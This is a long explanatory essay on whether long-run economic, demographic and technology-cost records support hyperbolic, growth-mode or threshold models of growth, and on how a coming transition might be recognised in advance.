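England has the most detailed record that spans the industrial transition. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry et al., 2015) estimates output year by year from manor accounts, lists of dead farmers' possessions, and records of tin, iron, cloth and coal. By these estimates, income per person roughly doubled between 1270 and 1700, mostly in two spurts, after the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century, with long flat stretches between.

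The wage record looks different. Economic historians have collected day wages for builders and farm workers going back to the thirteenth century, and in Gregory Clark's series a day's wage around 1800 bought no more than it had in the mid-fifteenth century. Both records could be right if people came to work more days a year. Going from 200 to 300 days raises yearly income by half at the same daily wage. But few employers recorded how many days a labourer worked elsewhere, so historians have to estimate the yearly total.

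England's wage and output records conflict for the same centuries in which the models' predictions differ. The wages fit a long stagnation that ended around 1800, as in unified growth theory. The output figures fit an economy that had already begun to grow in steps, which is hard to reconcile with either a sharp switch or a smooth hyperbola. England is also a single case, and historians have studied it so closely partly because it industrialized first.

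### Patents and fees

Patent counts have almost no counting error, but what they measure can change suddenly. In 1883 the British Parliament cut the initial fee from £25 to £4, and applications rose from about 6,000 that year to about 17,000 the next. Someone who had only the counts might well have mistaken this rise for a phase transition.

The American patent series to which Solé and colleagues fitted a hyperbola has similar breaks, because Congress abolished the examination of patents in 1793 and restored it in 1836. The series also begins after industrialization was under way in Britain, so researchers can use it to compare growth rates within the industrial era but not to show how that era began.

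### Six laws and 62 technologies

Costs of individual technologies allow much stricter tests, because there are many of them and they were recorded at the time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) presents yearly costs and production figures for 62 products, from transistors to beer, with each series covering 10 to 39 years.

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compares six proposed laws. Under Moore's law, in the general form used there, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Goddard's law replaces that total with the number produced in the current year. The other three are a delayed version of Wright's law and two combinations, Wright with Moore and Wright with Goddard.

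Nagy and colleagues ran a hindcast from each past year in turn, which gave 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. A combination of the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The more elaborate critical-date curves may also forecast badly even if they fit past data well, which is the main evidence their supporters cite.

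Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. If total production grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−mt), then

cost is proportional to (total production)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law. With production growing at 20 per cent a year and cost falling at 10 per cent, for example, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 29 per cent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law forecasts badly the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

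Only a sudden change in production can separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied the Second World War, when governments ordered ships and aircraft with little regard to price, and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time. A break in a chart of cost against time is ambiguous evidence for a phase transition, because a sudden increase in the growth of production would also make costs fall faster under an unchanged Wright's law.

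### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

Nagy and colleagues assumed that costs return to a trend line after a disturbance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that disturbances last. In their model, the logarithm of cost moves each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to

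τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks adding up, and the second from error in the estimated drift. With m = 5, the typical error is about nine times as large after 20 years as after one.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. In 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. The errors were larger than the simplest version of the formula allows, which Farmer and Lafond explain by a tendency for good years to follow good years and bad years bad ones. For solar panels, the model gave about a 5 per cent chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

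In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to end up slightly higher than predicted, so progress was slower than a constant rate implied. If progress had been accelerating, costs would have ended up lower than predicted. However, there are fewer data for forecasts that long, and the selection leaves out products such as crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Changes in quality also make costs hard to compare over time, because a 1970 television set isn't the same product as a 1950 one.

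### What steady cost declines imply

Steady exponential declines in cost count against some models of accelerating progress, but short series can rule out only those that predict rapid acceleration. Suppose a cost falls by 7 per cent a year, with random yearly changes of about 8 percentage points, fairly typical of the chemicals in the data. If the decline were hyperbolic with a singularity 100 years away, the average rate would rise from 7.4 per cent in the first decade to 8.2 per cent in the second. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3.6 points between decades. Averaging across 53 unrelated technologies would reduce this to 0.5 points, but the 0.8-point acceleration would still be easy to miss. With a singularity only 30 years away, the rate would rise from 8.5 to 14.6 per cent, which would be clear in the pooled data.

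Steady cost declines in single technologies are also compatible with acceleration overall, because new technologies can improve faster than the ones they replace. Sustaining a steady decline can require growing effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Under the research law, this means that ideas got harder to find, which cost data alone would not show.

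Longer records do show acceleration. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers the best performance achieved at each date in data storage, data transmission and calculation, and the corresponding costs. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, and the storage series run from punch cards to optical disks. A plain exponential did not fit any of the six. A hyperbola fitted better, but so did two exponentials joined at a break. After a penalty for its extra parameter, the broken curve scored better than the hyperbola in five series, but the margins were too small to decide between them. The estimated dates of the singularities, when the hyperbolas would reach infinity, were too uncertain to be useful.

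The same history can fit a transition in the future or one in the past. In the abstract *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) interpret the hyperbola as a sign that a change of regime must come before the critical date. If the history is instead two joined exponentials, the change has already happened, and the economist William Nordhaus found a break in computing speeds around the Second World War.

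*Discovering a Regularity* (2019) uses a much longer record and reports faster-than-exponential progress over some 800 years of small arms, from bows to modern rifles. The trend appears in a composite measure but not in the energy of the projectiles. The researchers derived the measure's formula from the historical data, so the regularity may partly result from the search for it.

### The origins of farming

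Farming provides the best set of regional repeats. People took it up independently in at least half a dozen places, including south-western Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. The earliest of these cases began about 11,500 years ago, just after the last ice age, and the latest about 5,000 years ago. Before then, modern humans had existed for some 300,000 years without farming anywhere, as far as archaeologists can tell.

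Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that climate was in effect the control parameter. Ice and ocean cores show that the last ice age was dry and that its climate swung widely within decades or centuries. People who depended on a few crops could hardly have adapted quickly enough. The air also held about a third less carbon dioxide than it did later, which slowed plant growth. Farming became possible once the climate warmed and stabilized. In the long run it also became compulsory, because farmers could outnumber foragers on the same land.

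They reject the older idea that population growth forced people to farm, because populations can grow too fast for that to explain when farming began. At 1 per cent a year, a population grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand years, so foragers would have filled their land long before the ice age ended.

If six regions had each been equally likely to start farming at any time in the last 50,000 years, the probability that all six would start in the last 11,600 years, as they did, would be about 1 in 6,400. This is evidence against a constant chance of starting, but not against Kremer's model, in which inventions accumulate and farming should also come late. Even in that model, though, separate populations of very different sizes would need some luck to start farming within a few thousand years of each other.

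There are three good objections to climate as the whole explanation. The delay between the end of the ice age and the start of farming ranged from almost nothing to more than 6,000 years, and Australians never took up farming at all, so a stable climate can at most have made farming possible. No farming is known from an earlier warm period, about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, which suggests that people also needed better tools or larger networks. About 23,000 years ago, in the middle of the ice age, people at Ohalo II in Israel were already gathering wild cereals and perhaps sowing some.

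If Richerson and colleagues are even partly right, the hunting phase ended because the climate changed, rather than because output had doubled a certain number of times. Hanson's and Erdil's forecasts would then lose one of the two phase lengths they rely on.

Genetic evidence raises a further problem for the hunting phase. Newberry cites a study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011), which found that populations grew about five times as fast after the invention of farming as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. Hanson's growth rates for farming and hunting differ by a factor of 250. The figures are compatible if hunter-gatherers often grew quite quickly and then lost their gains, but in that case hunting wasn't a steady exponential phase.

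### Thresholds in the Seshat databank

Seshat, a databank of past societies, records repeated cases of a later change, the rise of large states. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) used it to score more than 400 societies in 30 regions on 51 features, at intervals of a century. They combined these features into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. They found that a single scale of complexity captured about three quarters of the variation.

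Jaeweon Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked at the order in which the measures rose. Small societies mostly grew in population and territory. Beyond a certain size, called the scale threshold, they mostly developed writing, record-keeping and money. Beyond a second point, the information threshold, they grew in size again. Shin and colleagues suggest that a society can outgrow its ability to handle information, which might explain some collapses with no obvious outside cause.

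The scoring could partly explain the second threshold. A society that already has writing, written laws and coins can't score much higher on information, but its population can keep growing. The data would then show a turn back towards size even if information did nothing to make growth easier. Missing evidence is another concern. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a different Seshat study, on religion, after critics showed that its conclusion depended on counting unknown cases as absences.

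The thresholds also concern the size and organisation of societies, not the pace of technology. To test a growth-mode model, researchers would have to check whether societies grew more per century after crossing the information threshold than before. The thirty regions provide far fewer than thirty independent cases for that test, because neighbours copied each other and people invented writing independently only three or four times.

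## Which model of growth do statistical tests on the past favour?

Even rough records can count against a model of growth if its predictions differ enough from those of other models. Between transitions, a hyperbolic model predicts that the growth rate keeps rising as the economy gets larger, while a growth-mode model predicts that it stays steady. A threshold model can predict either, depending on how strong the feedback was at the time.

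The errors around a fitted curve also help show whether the curve is right. If it is, and the errors in the estimates are independent, the points should lie above and below it in no particular order. A smooth curve fitted to a history with a sudden jump will have long runs of points on the same side. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman complains that most work on long-run growth ignores such patterns in the errors. He argues that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits any record if the errors can take any form. An S-curve that levelled off in 1950 would "fit" world population too, if every later point were allowed to lie above it.

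However, runs of errors don't always mean the curve is wrong, because the effects of a plague can last for generations. A fair test therefore has to compare each observation with a forecast that starts from the previous one.

### Growth with lasting shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds such a test by adding decay and random shocks to the growth law:

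dY = (sY^(1+ε) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+ε))·dW

Y is GWP, and s corresponds to the constant c. The decay rate, δ, is negative because tools wear out and people forget skills. dW is a random step, as likely to be up as down, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the square root because it makes the equation solvable. Substituting X = Y^(−ε) turns it into an equation that financial economists use to model interest rates. GWP becomes infinite if X, which moves randomly, ever reaches zero.

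Kremer's regressions treated the errors in different intervals as independent. Roodman objects that a decade of unusually fast growth leaves a larger economy, which then tends to grow faster in the next decade. Without decay, the time left before a singularity is proportional to Y^(−ε). If ε is 0.55, a random shock that makes the economy 10 per cent larger cuts the remaining time by about 5 per cent. That is 200 years if the singularity is 4,000 years away, and one year if it is 20 years away.

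Roodman chose the values of s, ε, δ and σ that make each observation as probable as possible given the one before. His preferred series has 36 estimates of world output, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The earliest estimates count about a third as much as modern ones because they are less certain. After 1950 he used roughly one figure per decade, since short-term swings in yearly data could hide the long-run tendency. When he tried the method on simulated histories, its estimates of ε typically varied by 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method.

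For the real history, he found ε = 0.55 ± 0.05, about half of Kremer's value but far above zero. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that doubling the size of the world economy multiplies its absolute growth by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, which puts ε between 0.5 and 0.75.

When Roodman's model starts from 2019, its median date for the singularity is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. It puts the chance that the singularity never comes at about 1 in 10^69, but this is a probability within the model, whose equation allows almost no other outcome, and not a realistic estimate for the world. Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC are much less predictable. Roodman's plain-language account for Open Philanthropy gives their median singularity date as 1527, but of the twenty histories it plots, one reaches the singularity by 3000 BC and others still haven't by AD 5000.

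Roodman posted a copy of the paper to a preprint server in May 2026, but its title page is still dated June 2020 and its data end in 2019. This copy gives the same median date as the Open Philanthropy account.

### Which data move the date

Roodman repeated the fit with other data:

| Data | ε | Median date of singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Starting in one million BC | 0.63 | 2041 |
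| Starting in one million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, uncertain figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred series, uncertain figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

He raised and lowered the figures by multiplying or dividing the earliest ones by about 2.7 and later ones by less. This hardly changed the date. But each adjustment shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so the test doesn't show what happens if some are too high and others too low.

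Recent data matter much more. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 made the median date of the singularity 16 years later, a delay almost as long as the period added. De Long's date has already passed. On a smooth hyperbola with an ε of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, the world economy would grow by 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 and almost 9 per cent in 2026, but the actual rate has been about 3 per cent.

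Even a good fit to the past wouldn't show what happens at the critical date. In a version of the model with several inputs, Roodman let production use up natural resources that renew slowly. Growth accelerated as before, but the resources ran out as the explosion approached, and output fell to zero.

### A threshold a million years ago

The decay term gives Roodman's model a threshold of its own. Without shocks, the economy explodes if sY^ε is larger than the decay rate and otherwise shrinks forever. With his estimates for the record since one million BC, the threshold is a GWP of about $77 million, enough for about 190,000 people at $400 each. His starting population of 125,000 is below that, so without shocks the modelled economy would shrink.

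Only a lucky series of shocks could then have saved our ancestors. When Roodman simulated 99 histories from that starting point, growth took off in just one, and he calculates a 98 per cent chance that it would never explode. He points out that this need not refute the model, because we could only be here to study the question if our ancestors had been lucky. But it could also mean that the same four numbers can't describe both the Stone Age and the present. He prefers to start in 10,000 BC, well after language had changed how ideas spread. In effect, he concedes that growth went through at least one change that his equation doesn't explain.

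### What surprises the model

In his most direct test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date, then compared its forecast with the actual value for that date. GWP in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulated paths. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those forecasts included the start of industrialization. Since 1990, four values in a row have been low relative to the forecasts.

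If the model were right, the 14 percentiles he calculated would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 in no particular order. The chance of finding three in a row above 90 anywhere among them would be about 1 in 90. In the fit to the whole record, the percentiles climb from 1820 to 1913 and then fall with every observation from 1960 on. Fitting a smooth hyperbola to a history with a jump followed by fairly steady growth would be expected to produce long runs like these.

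Roodman doesn't dispute this, and he puts significant weight on the possibility that all episodes of acceleration are in the past. The test clearly rejects a constant growth rate for all of history, and it gives moderate evidence against smooth acceleration. It doesn't compare either model with a growth-mode model that also has random shocks.

### The record without its doubtful parts

Garfinkel tested a more specific claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. This is Kremer's version of the hyperbola, with ε = 1. Every theory of the industrial revolution must account for faster growth afterwards, but Kremer's also predicts that growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years. Garfinkel therefore looked mainly at data from before the industrial revolution.

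Very little of the pattern remained. When he fitted the growth law to population estimates up to 1700, the plausible range for ε was about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value but includes zero, so the data are consistent with steady growth. Negative values would mean that growth slowed as the population rose.

Much depends on the population estimate for the year 1. With Kremer's estimate of 170 million, growth speeds up after that date. With 255 million, which is within the range of published estimates, growth slows from 0.042 per cent a year before that date to 0.034 per cent between then and 1500.

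The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for these 1,500 years are too noisy to show acceleration, but he thinks leaving them out matters little. If growth tends to change after a certain number of doublings, each period should count according to how many it contains. The population doubled about ten and a half times between 10,000 BC and 2000, and only 1.3 of those doublings fell between the years 1 and 1500. Someone who expects changes at random calendar dates should give those centuries much more weight. The choice between counting doublings and counting years also made a large difference to the prior probability of another transition.

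Christiano also argues that growth visibly accelerated over several centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and that three exponentials fit this badly. Garfinkel replies that a transition from one kind of economy to another can easily take centuries and needn't follow a neat formula. The spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas after 1500 also raised population in a way that probably won't recur. *A note on historical economic growth* favours acceleration, but calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)".

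### Roodman's reply

Roodman's main objection is that Garfinkel tested the wrong value. Any ε above zero produces a singularity, so rejecting ε = 1 only shows that Kremer's exponent was too high. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 overlaps with the lower part of Roodman's, so we can't distinguish slow hyperbolic growth from steady growth using the pre-industrial record alone.

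Roodman adds that a history of distinct episodes could still end in a singularity. Suppose each growth mode lasts 8 doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before. If the next mode doubles the economy every two weeks, it will last 16 weeks. The one after that will last about 18 hours, the next about 7 minutes, and all later modes together a few seconds more. A regular series of ever faster modes therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does. It avoids this only if the series stops, if later modes speed up less, or if a mode can't start until something slow has happened, such as building new factories.

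Garfinkel and Roodman agree more about archaeology. Garfinkel collected studies that estimate past populations from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. Many show a spurt of growth in a region, which the researchers usually link to the start of intensive farming there. Roodman calls this his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay because it suggests that farming brought a distinct acceleration in one region after another.

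Christiano is less convinced by this evidence. The supposed turning point differs between studies, and researchers may have chosen it after seeing where the curve bends. People who take up farming also leave different kinds of remains, so the number of radiocarbon dates can rise faster than the population. Garfinkel himself thinks there is about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the two views.

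### Free parameters and blurred transitions

A similar argument took place in 2022 in the comments under Erdil's *Phase transitions and AGI*. One side said that growth-mode models fit history well because they have so many free parameters (numbers the modeller can adjust). The other said that the transitions were real, but that world totals blur them because regions went through them at different times.

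By the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule of thumb, each extra parameter has to make the data √n times as probable to justify including it, where n is the number of observations. With Roodman's 36 observations, that is a factor of 6. Hanson's model has eight parameters and Roodman's has four, so Hanson's would have to make the data about 6^4, or 1,300, times as probable as Roodman's does to score equally well. The factor would be larger if Hanson's model had to include parameters for the size of the shocks, as Roodman's does.

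Random shocks make it even easier to find phases that aren't there. Christiano fitted curves to simulated growth that was continuous but noisy, and found that two exponentials joined at a well-chosen date often seemed to fit well. A growth-mode model would be more convincing if its supporters chose the break dates beforehand from evidence about technology.

The reply about regions is also sound. If ten regions started at equal size, and every 20 years a different region's annual growth suddenly jumped from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the world's growth rate would be 0.3 per cent just after the first jump, 0.85 per cent after 40 years and 1.7 per cent after a century. No region would ever grow at any of these rates, but world totals would appear to accelerate smoothly, so only regional data can show whether the changes were abrupt.

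### When did English productivity start to grow?

One regional test comes from England. Wages there rose after the Black Death simply because fewer workers shared the same land, so wages alone are a poor guide to productivity. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson therefore estimated how much wages normally fall when the number of workers rises, and counted only departures from that relation as changes in productivity.

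They found no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600. Productivity then grew by about 4 per cent per decade until 1810 and by about 18 per cent per decade from 1810 to 1870. It would double in about 177 years at the first rate and in about 42 years at the second.

A smooth hyperbola fits this sequence poorly. One that matches the total growth in the two later periods reaches infinity in the mid-1880s. It also implies that productivity rose by roughly 60 per cent between 1250 and 1600, whereas the estimated growth is zero. Kremer's mechanism could still hold, because England's population was no larger in 1600 than before the Black Death, and England is too small to represent the world. But the poor fit is evidence against smooth acceleration in the country that industrialized first.

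The growth-mode model does better, although the details differ from Hanson's version because growth began two centuries before the factory age and rose in two steps instead of one. Unified growth theory, a threshold model, can explain an escape from stagnation, but this early start makes the late spread of schooling even harder for it to explain.

The method used by Bouscasse and colleagues somewhat favours steps. It lets average growth change only at particular dates, so a gradual acceleration would also appear as a series of steps. The long flat stretch before 1600 is therefore stronger evidence than the exact dates of the breaks.

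### Does productivity grow by addition?

Growth-mode models usually assume exponential growth within each phase. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, test this assumption on total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They compare two rules for its level, A:

additive: next A = A + b

exponential: next A = A·(1 + g)

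Each rule also has random errors, and b and g can drift over time. In the growth law, exponential growth means ε = 0 and additive growth means ε = −1, in which case each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Since 1947, American productivity has risen each year by about 2.5 per cent of its 1947 level. After 40 years it had doubled, so the same increment was 1.25 per cent of the new level. Additive growth therefore accounts for the slowdown in percentage growth that economists have spent decades trying to explain. When Jones and colleagues fitted both models to data from 1947 to 1983, the additive model predicted productivity up to 2019 well, while the exponential model's predictions were far too high.

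To compare exponential and additive growth formally, Jones and colleagues used American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out most of the Second World War. Each year, both models forecast productivity ten years ahead, and each model's score was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual value. The difference between the total scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Jones and colleagues started with a 90 per cent probability for exponential growth. The data up to 1960 hardly changed this, but later data steadily raised the probability of additive growth, which was close to 100 per cent by 2022.

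The analysis also counted only a quarter of the difference in the models' scores, to guard against overconfidence. A lead of 10 therefore multiplies the odds by about 12, instead of the usual 22,000 or so. This is sensible because the usual formula assumes that one of the two models is exactly right.

The additive model also made smaller errors when forecasting ten years ahead in 22 of 23 countries with data since 1950, and in the median country its typical error was 56 per cent as large. (The exception is Greece in the detailed results but Ireland in the paper's text.) Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan also rose roughly in a straight line during their economic "miracles". China's record is ambiguous because its growth changed abruptly around 1980.

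### What additive growth means for the three kinds of model

The result counts against critical-date models for the last 90 years, because a hyperbola curves upwards even more than an exponential, which already curves too much to fit the data. But Jones and colleagues did not test a hyperbola, and GWP also depends on population and capital, which have grown too. In standard theory, if capital earns a third of income, output per hour rises as A^1.5, where A is productivity, so yearly gains in income get larger even when yearly gains in productivity don't.

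The evidence for phases looks better. The yearly increment in American productivity more than tripled between the early twentieth century and 1950, with a break around 1930, and neither the additive nor the exponential model could have forecast this change. When Jones and colleagues allowed breaks in both models, the additive model still did better, even when the exponential model had one more break. Earlier work by Philippon fits separate straight lines to the productivity of the leading economies for 1650 to 1830, 1830 to 1930 and 1930 to the present. Jones and colleagues note that the 1830 break is consistent with the English estimates.

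These growth modes differ in kind from Hanson's. Percentage growth jumps at each break and then declines, so a phase has no typical doubling time, and counting doublings is a poor way to predict the next transition. If the American pattern continues from 2019, productivity will take about 112 years to double again, compared with 56 for the previous doubling. The completed phases lasted 180 and 100 years, and the present one has lasted 96. The starting dates are too approximate, and the phases too few, to show whether a new one is due.

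For threshold models, additive growth suggests that improvements have been getting harder to find. If the number of researchers had stayed constant, additive growth would mean that β in the research law is 1. But the number has grown greatly, so β must be higher. Roodman cites Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for the American economy since 1930. Even if added researchers never duplicated each other's work, the returns ratio would then be only about 0.32, far below the threshold for a loop that runs through research alone.

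That doesn't rule out explosive growth through a wider feedback loop. In Roodman's model with several inputs, output also funds more people, machines and education, which all raise output further. Growth is then explosive for any β below about 10. American growth since 1930 could therefore have been explosive, even with ideas hard to find, if higher output had led to a larger workforce, as it did in Kremer's Malthusian model.

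## Could a transition be recognised while it is happening?

An explosion is harder to recognise as it begins than in hindsight, because the early part of a hyperbola looks much like an exponential. A warning is useful only if it comes well before the critical date, and how early it can come depends partly on whether progress is smooth or comes in large jumps.

### When improvements arrive at random

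On a smooth hyperbola, the critical date is a single number. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements, each of which multiplies the level of technology, A, by 1 + h. The wait for the next improvement is random, with an average of

1/(κA^ε)

where κ is a constant. Each improvement shortens the next average wait by a factor of (1 + h)^ε. Growth still explodes whenever ε is positive, but the date now depends on luck.

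Suppose that each improvement doubles A, that ε is 0.39 and that the first wait averages 4.5 months. The average time to the explosion is then 19 months, as on the smooth curve with the same values, but there is a 14 per cent chance that it happens within a year and a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than 32 months. Most of the spread comes from the first few waits, which are the longest. If progress consists of many small improvements instead, short and long waits largely cancel out.

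| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average time to explosion, months | Middle 90 per cent of outcomes, months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 |

As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty in its forecast date shrinks in months but not as a proportion of the time left, even for a forecaster who knows ε and κ exactly. This is because, after any improvement, the rest of the process is a copy of the whole process with every wait shortened by the same factor. If each improvement is a doubling, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times. So when the next doubling is expected to take a week, the explosion is probably two to seven weeks away. The forecast date also jumps earlier with each improvement and drifts later between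 improvements.

This makes a calendar date a poor trigger for action. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so the government is already late. This calculation does not include uncertainty about ε, which produces the 1/t tail.

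### How many improvements reveal an acceleration?

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could distinguish this process from steady exponential growth, in which the average wait never changes. Let

ℓ = ε·ln(1 + h)

be the amount by which the logarithm of the arrival rate rises with each improvement. After k improvements, the logarithms of the rates under the two hypotheses differ by kℓ. Each wait provides evidence roughly in proportion to the square of that difference, so the total after n waits grows as ℓ²n³. For small ℓ, the observer can keep the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a missed explosion both below a chosen level once ℓ²n³ reaches 12z², which gives

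n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3)·ℓ^(−2/3)

For a 5 per cent error, z is 1.645. With doubling-sized improvements and ε at 0.39, ℓ is 0.27. The two factors are then 3.19 and 2.39, and their product n is 7.6, or about eight doublings. Each improvement shrinks the expected time left by a factor of e^(−ℓ), so 87 per cent of the initial expected time has passed after 7.6 improvements.

The formula is slightly too optimistic here, because ℓ isn't very small. Calculated exactly, the error is still 6.4 per cent after eight doublings and falls to 3.3 per cent after nine. By then 91 per cent of the expected time has passed.

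| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Growth in A by then | Average months elapsed | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

How early an observer can recognise a transition depends on the size of the improvements. If progress comes in 1 per cent steps, the observer can tell while most of the time is still left, but if it comes in doublings, the pace has already risen more than tenfold by then. Nobody knows which row describes AI research, and Li and colleagues admit that h has no direct counterpart in the data.

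Their observer also has advantages that no real observer has. She knows the initial rate of improvement, exactly how fast it would accelerate, and that any acceleration began at the start of her record. She also makes only one decision, after a number of improvements fixed in advance. If she doesn't know the initial rate, Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that she needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, or about twelve doublings, with roughly three weeks left. If she doesn't know ℓ and it could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. If she checked after every improvement, she would get more false alarms, so she would need a stricter standard.

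Even seeing the improvements is difficult. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. Someone counting new ideas could have chosen 722, 719 or 372. But a real observer may have evidence that the phase-transition model leaves out, such as records of how much of the research AI is doing.

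A 5 per cent error rate is also fairly lenient for a rare event. If the prior probability of acceleration is 10 per cent, and the test has false-positive and false-negative rates of 5 per cent, an alarm raises the probability to 68 per cent, so about one alarm in three would be false.

In the model, every improvement speeds up the later ones by the same factor, so arrivals follow, on average, the kind of log-periodic waves that Johansen and Sornette looked for in population data. But at an ε of 0.39, the waves have a strength of only about 3 parts in 10^15 if each improvement doubles A. Their strength reaches 11 per cent if each improvement makes progress ten times as fast, which means multiplying A by about 370. The waves also appear only when one counts back from the actual date of the explosion, which an observer doesn't yet know.

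### Early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists have a different method, which doesn't require a growth law. A system near a threshold often takes longer to recover from small disturbances. They call this critical slowing down, and a magnet near its Curie point behaves in the same way. Suppose that a share φ of any disturbance is left after a year, and that a new random shock with variance σ² arrives each year. Neighbouring years then have a correlation of φ, the autocorrelation, and the series as a whole has a variance of

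σ²/(1 − φ²)

If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a disturbance takes about 22 years instead of 3 to shrink to a tenth of its size, and the variance roughly quadruples. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, by archaeologists working on the American Southwest, explains that recovery is extremely hard to measure in real systems. Researchers therefore look for rising autocorrelation and variance instead.

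In 2016 Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan looked for early warning signs of population collapse in nine regions of Neolithic Europe, using the number of radiocarbon dates as a rough measure of population. Populations had grown rapidly after farming arrived and later collapsed. In seven of the regions, autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse. In the Paris Basin, IFLScience reports, these signals appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago and the population fell about 6,225 years ago, so the signals came roughly 575 and 75 years ahead. Scheffer (2016), in *Anticipating societal collapse; Hints from the Stone Age*, discusses whether similar indicators could work for modern societies.

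Seven out of nine is a high rate, but every region in the test collapsed, so the test doesn't show how often the signals appear without a collapse. If half of all stable regions had them too, a signal would multiply the odds of a collapse by only about 1.6. Radiocarbon dates are also uncertain by decades or more, which makes neighbouring values similar. Downey and his colleagues concluded from simulations that such errors were unlikely to explain the pattern.

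Tree rings avoid much of the dating problem because they can show the exact year a tree was cut for a building. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* used a long record of this kind and again found slowing before several upheavals. Results from ecology are more mixed. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports a negative result and notes that different indicators seldom agree even within one study. Variance can fall before a transition as well as rise, according to work cited in *Distinctive patterns and signals at major environmental events and collapse zone boundaries*.

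### Transitions that would give no such warning

All of these tests concern societies or populations that were losing stability. The method only works if there is a resting state that gradually weakens, and most models of technological growth don't have one. In hyperbolic growth, for example, a lucky shock brings the critical date closer, and its effect keeps growing instead of fading.

Hanson's growth modes can also change without warning. While a new mode is small, it has no effect on how the old economy recovers from a bad harvest or a recession. A mode that doubles every two weeks would grow from a thousandth of world output to about half of it in 20 weeks. Most countries publish output figures quarterly, so only one or two new figures might appear in that time. An outside change, such as the end of the ice age, need not weaken the old state beforehand either.

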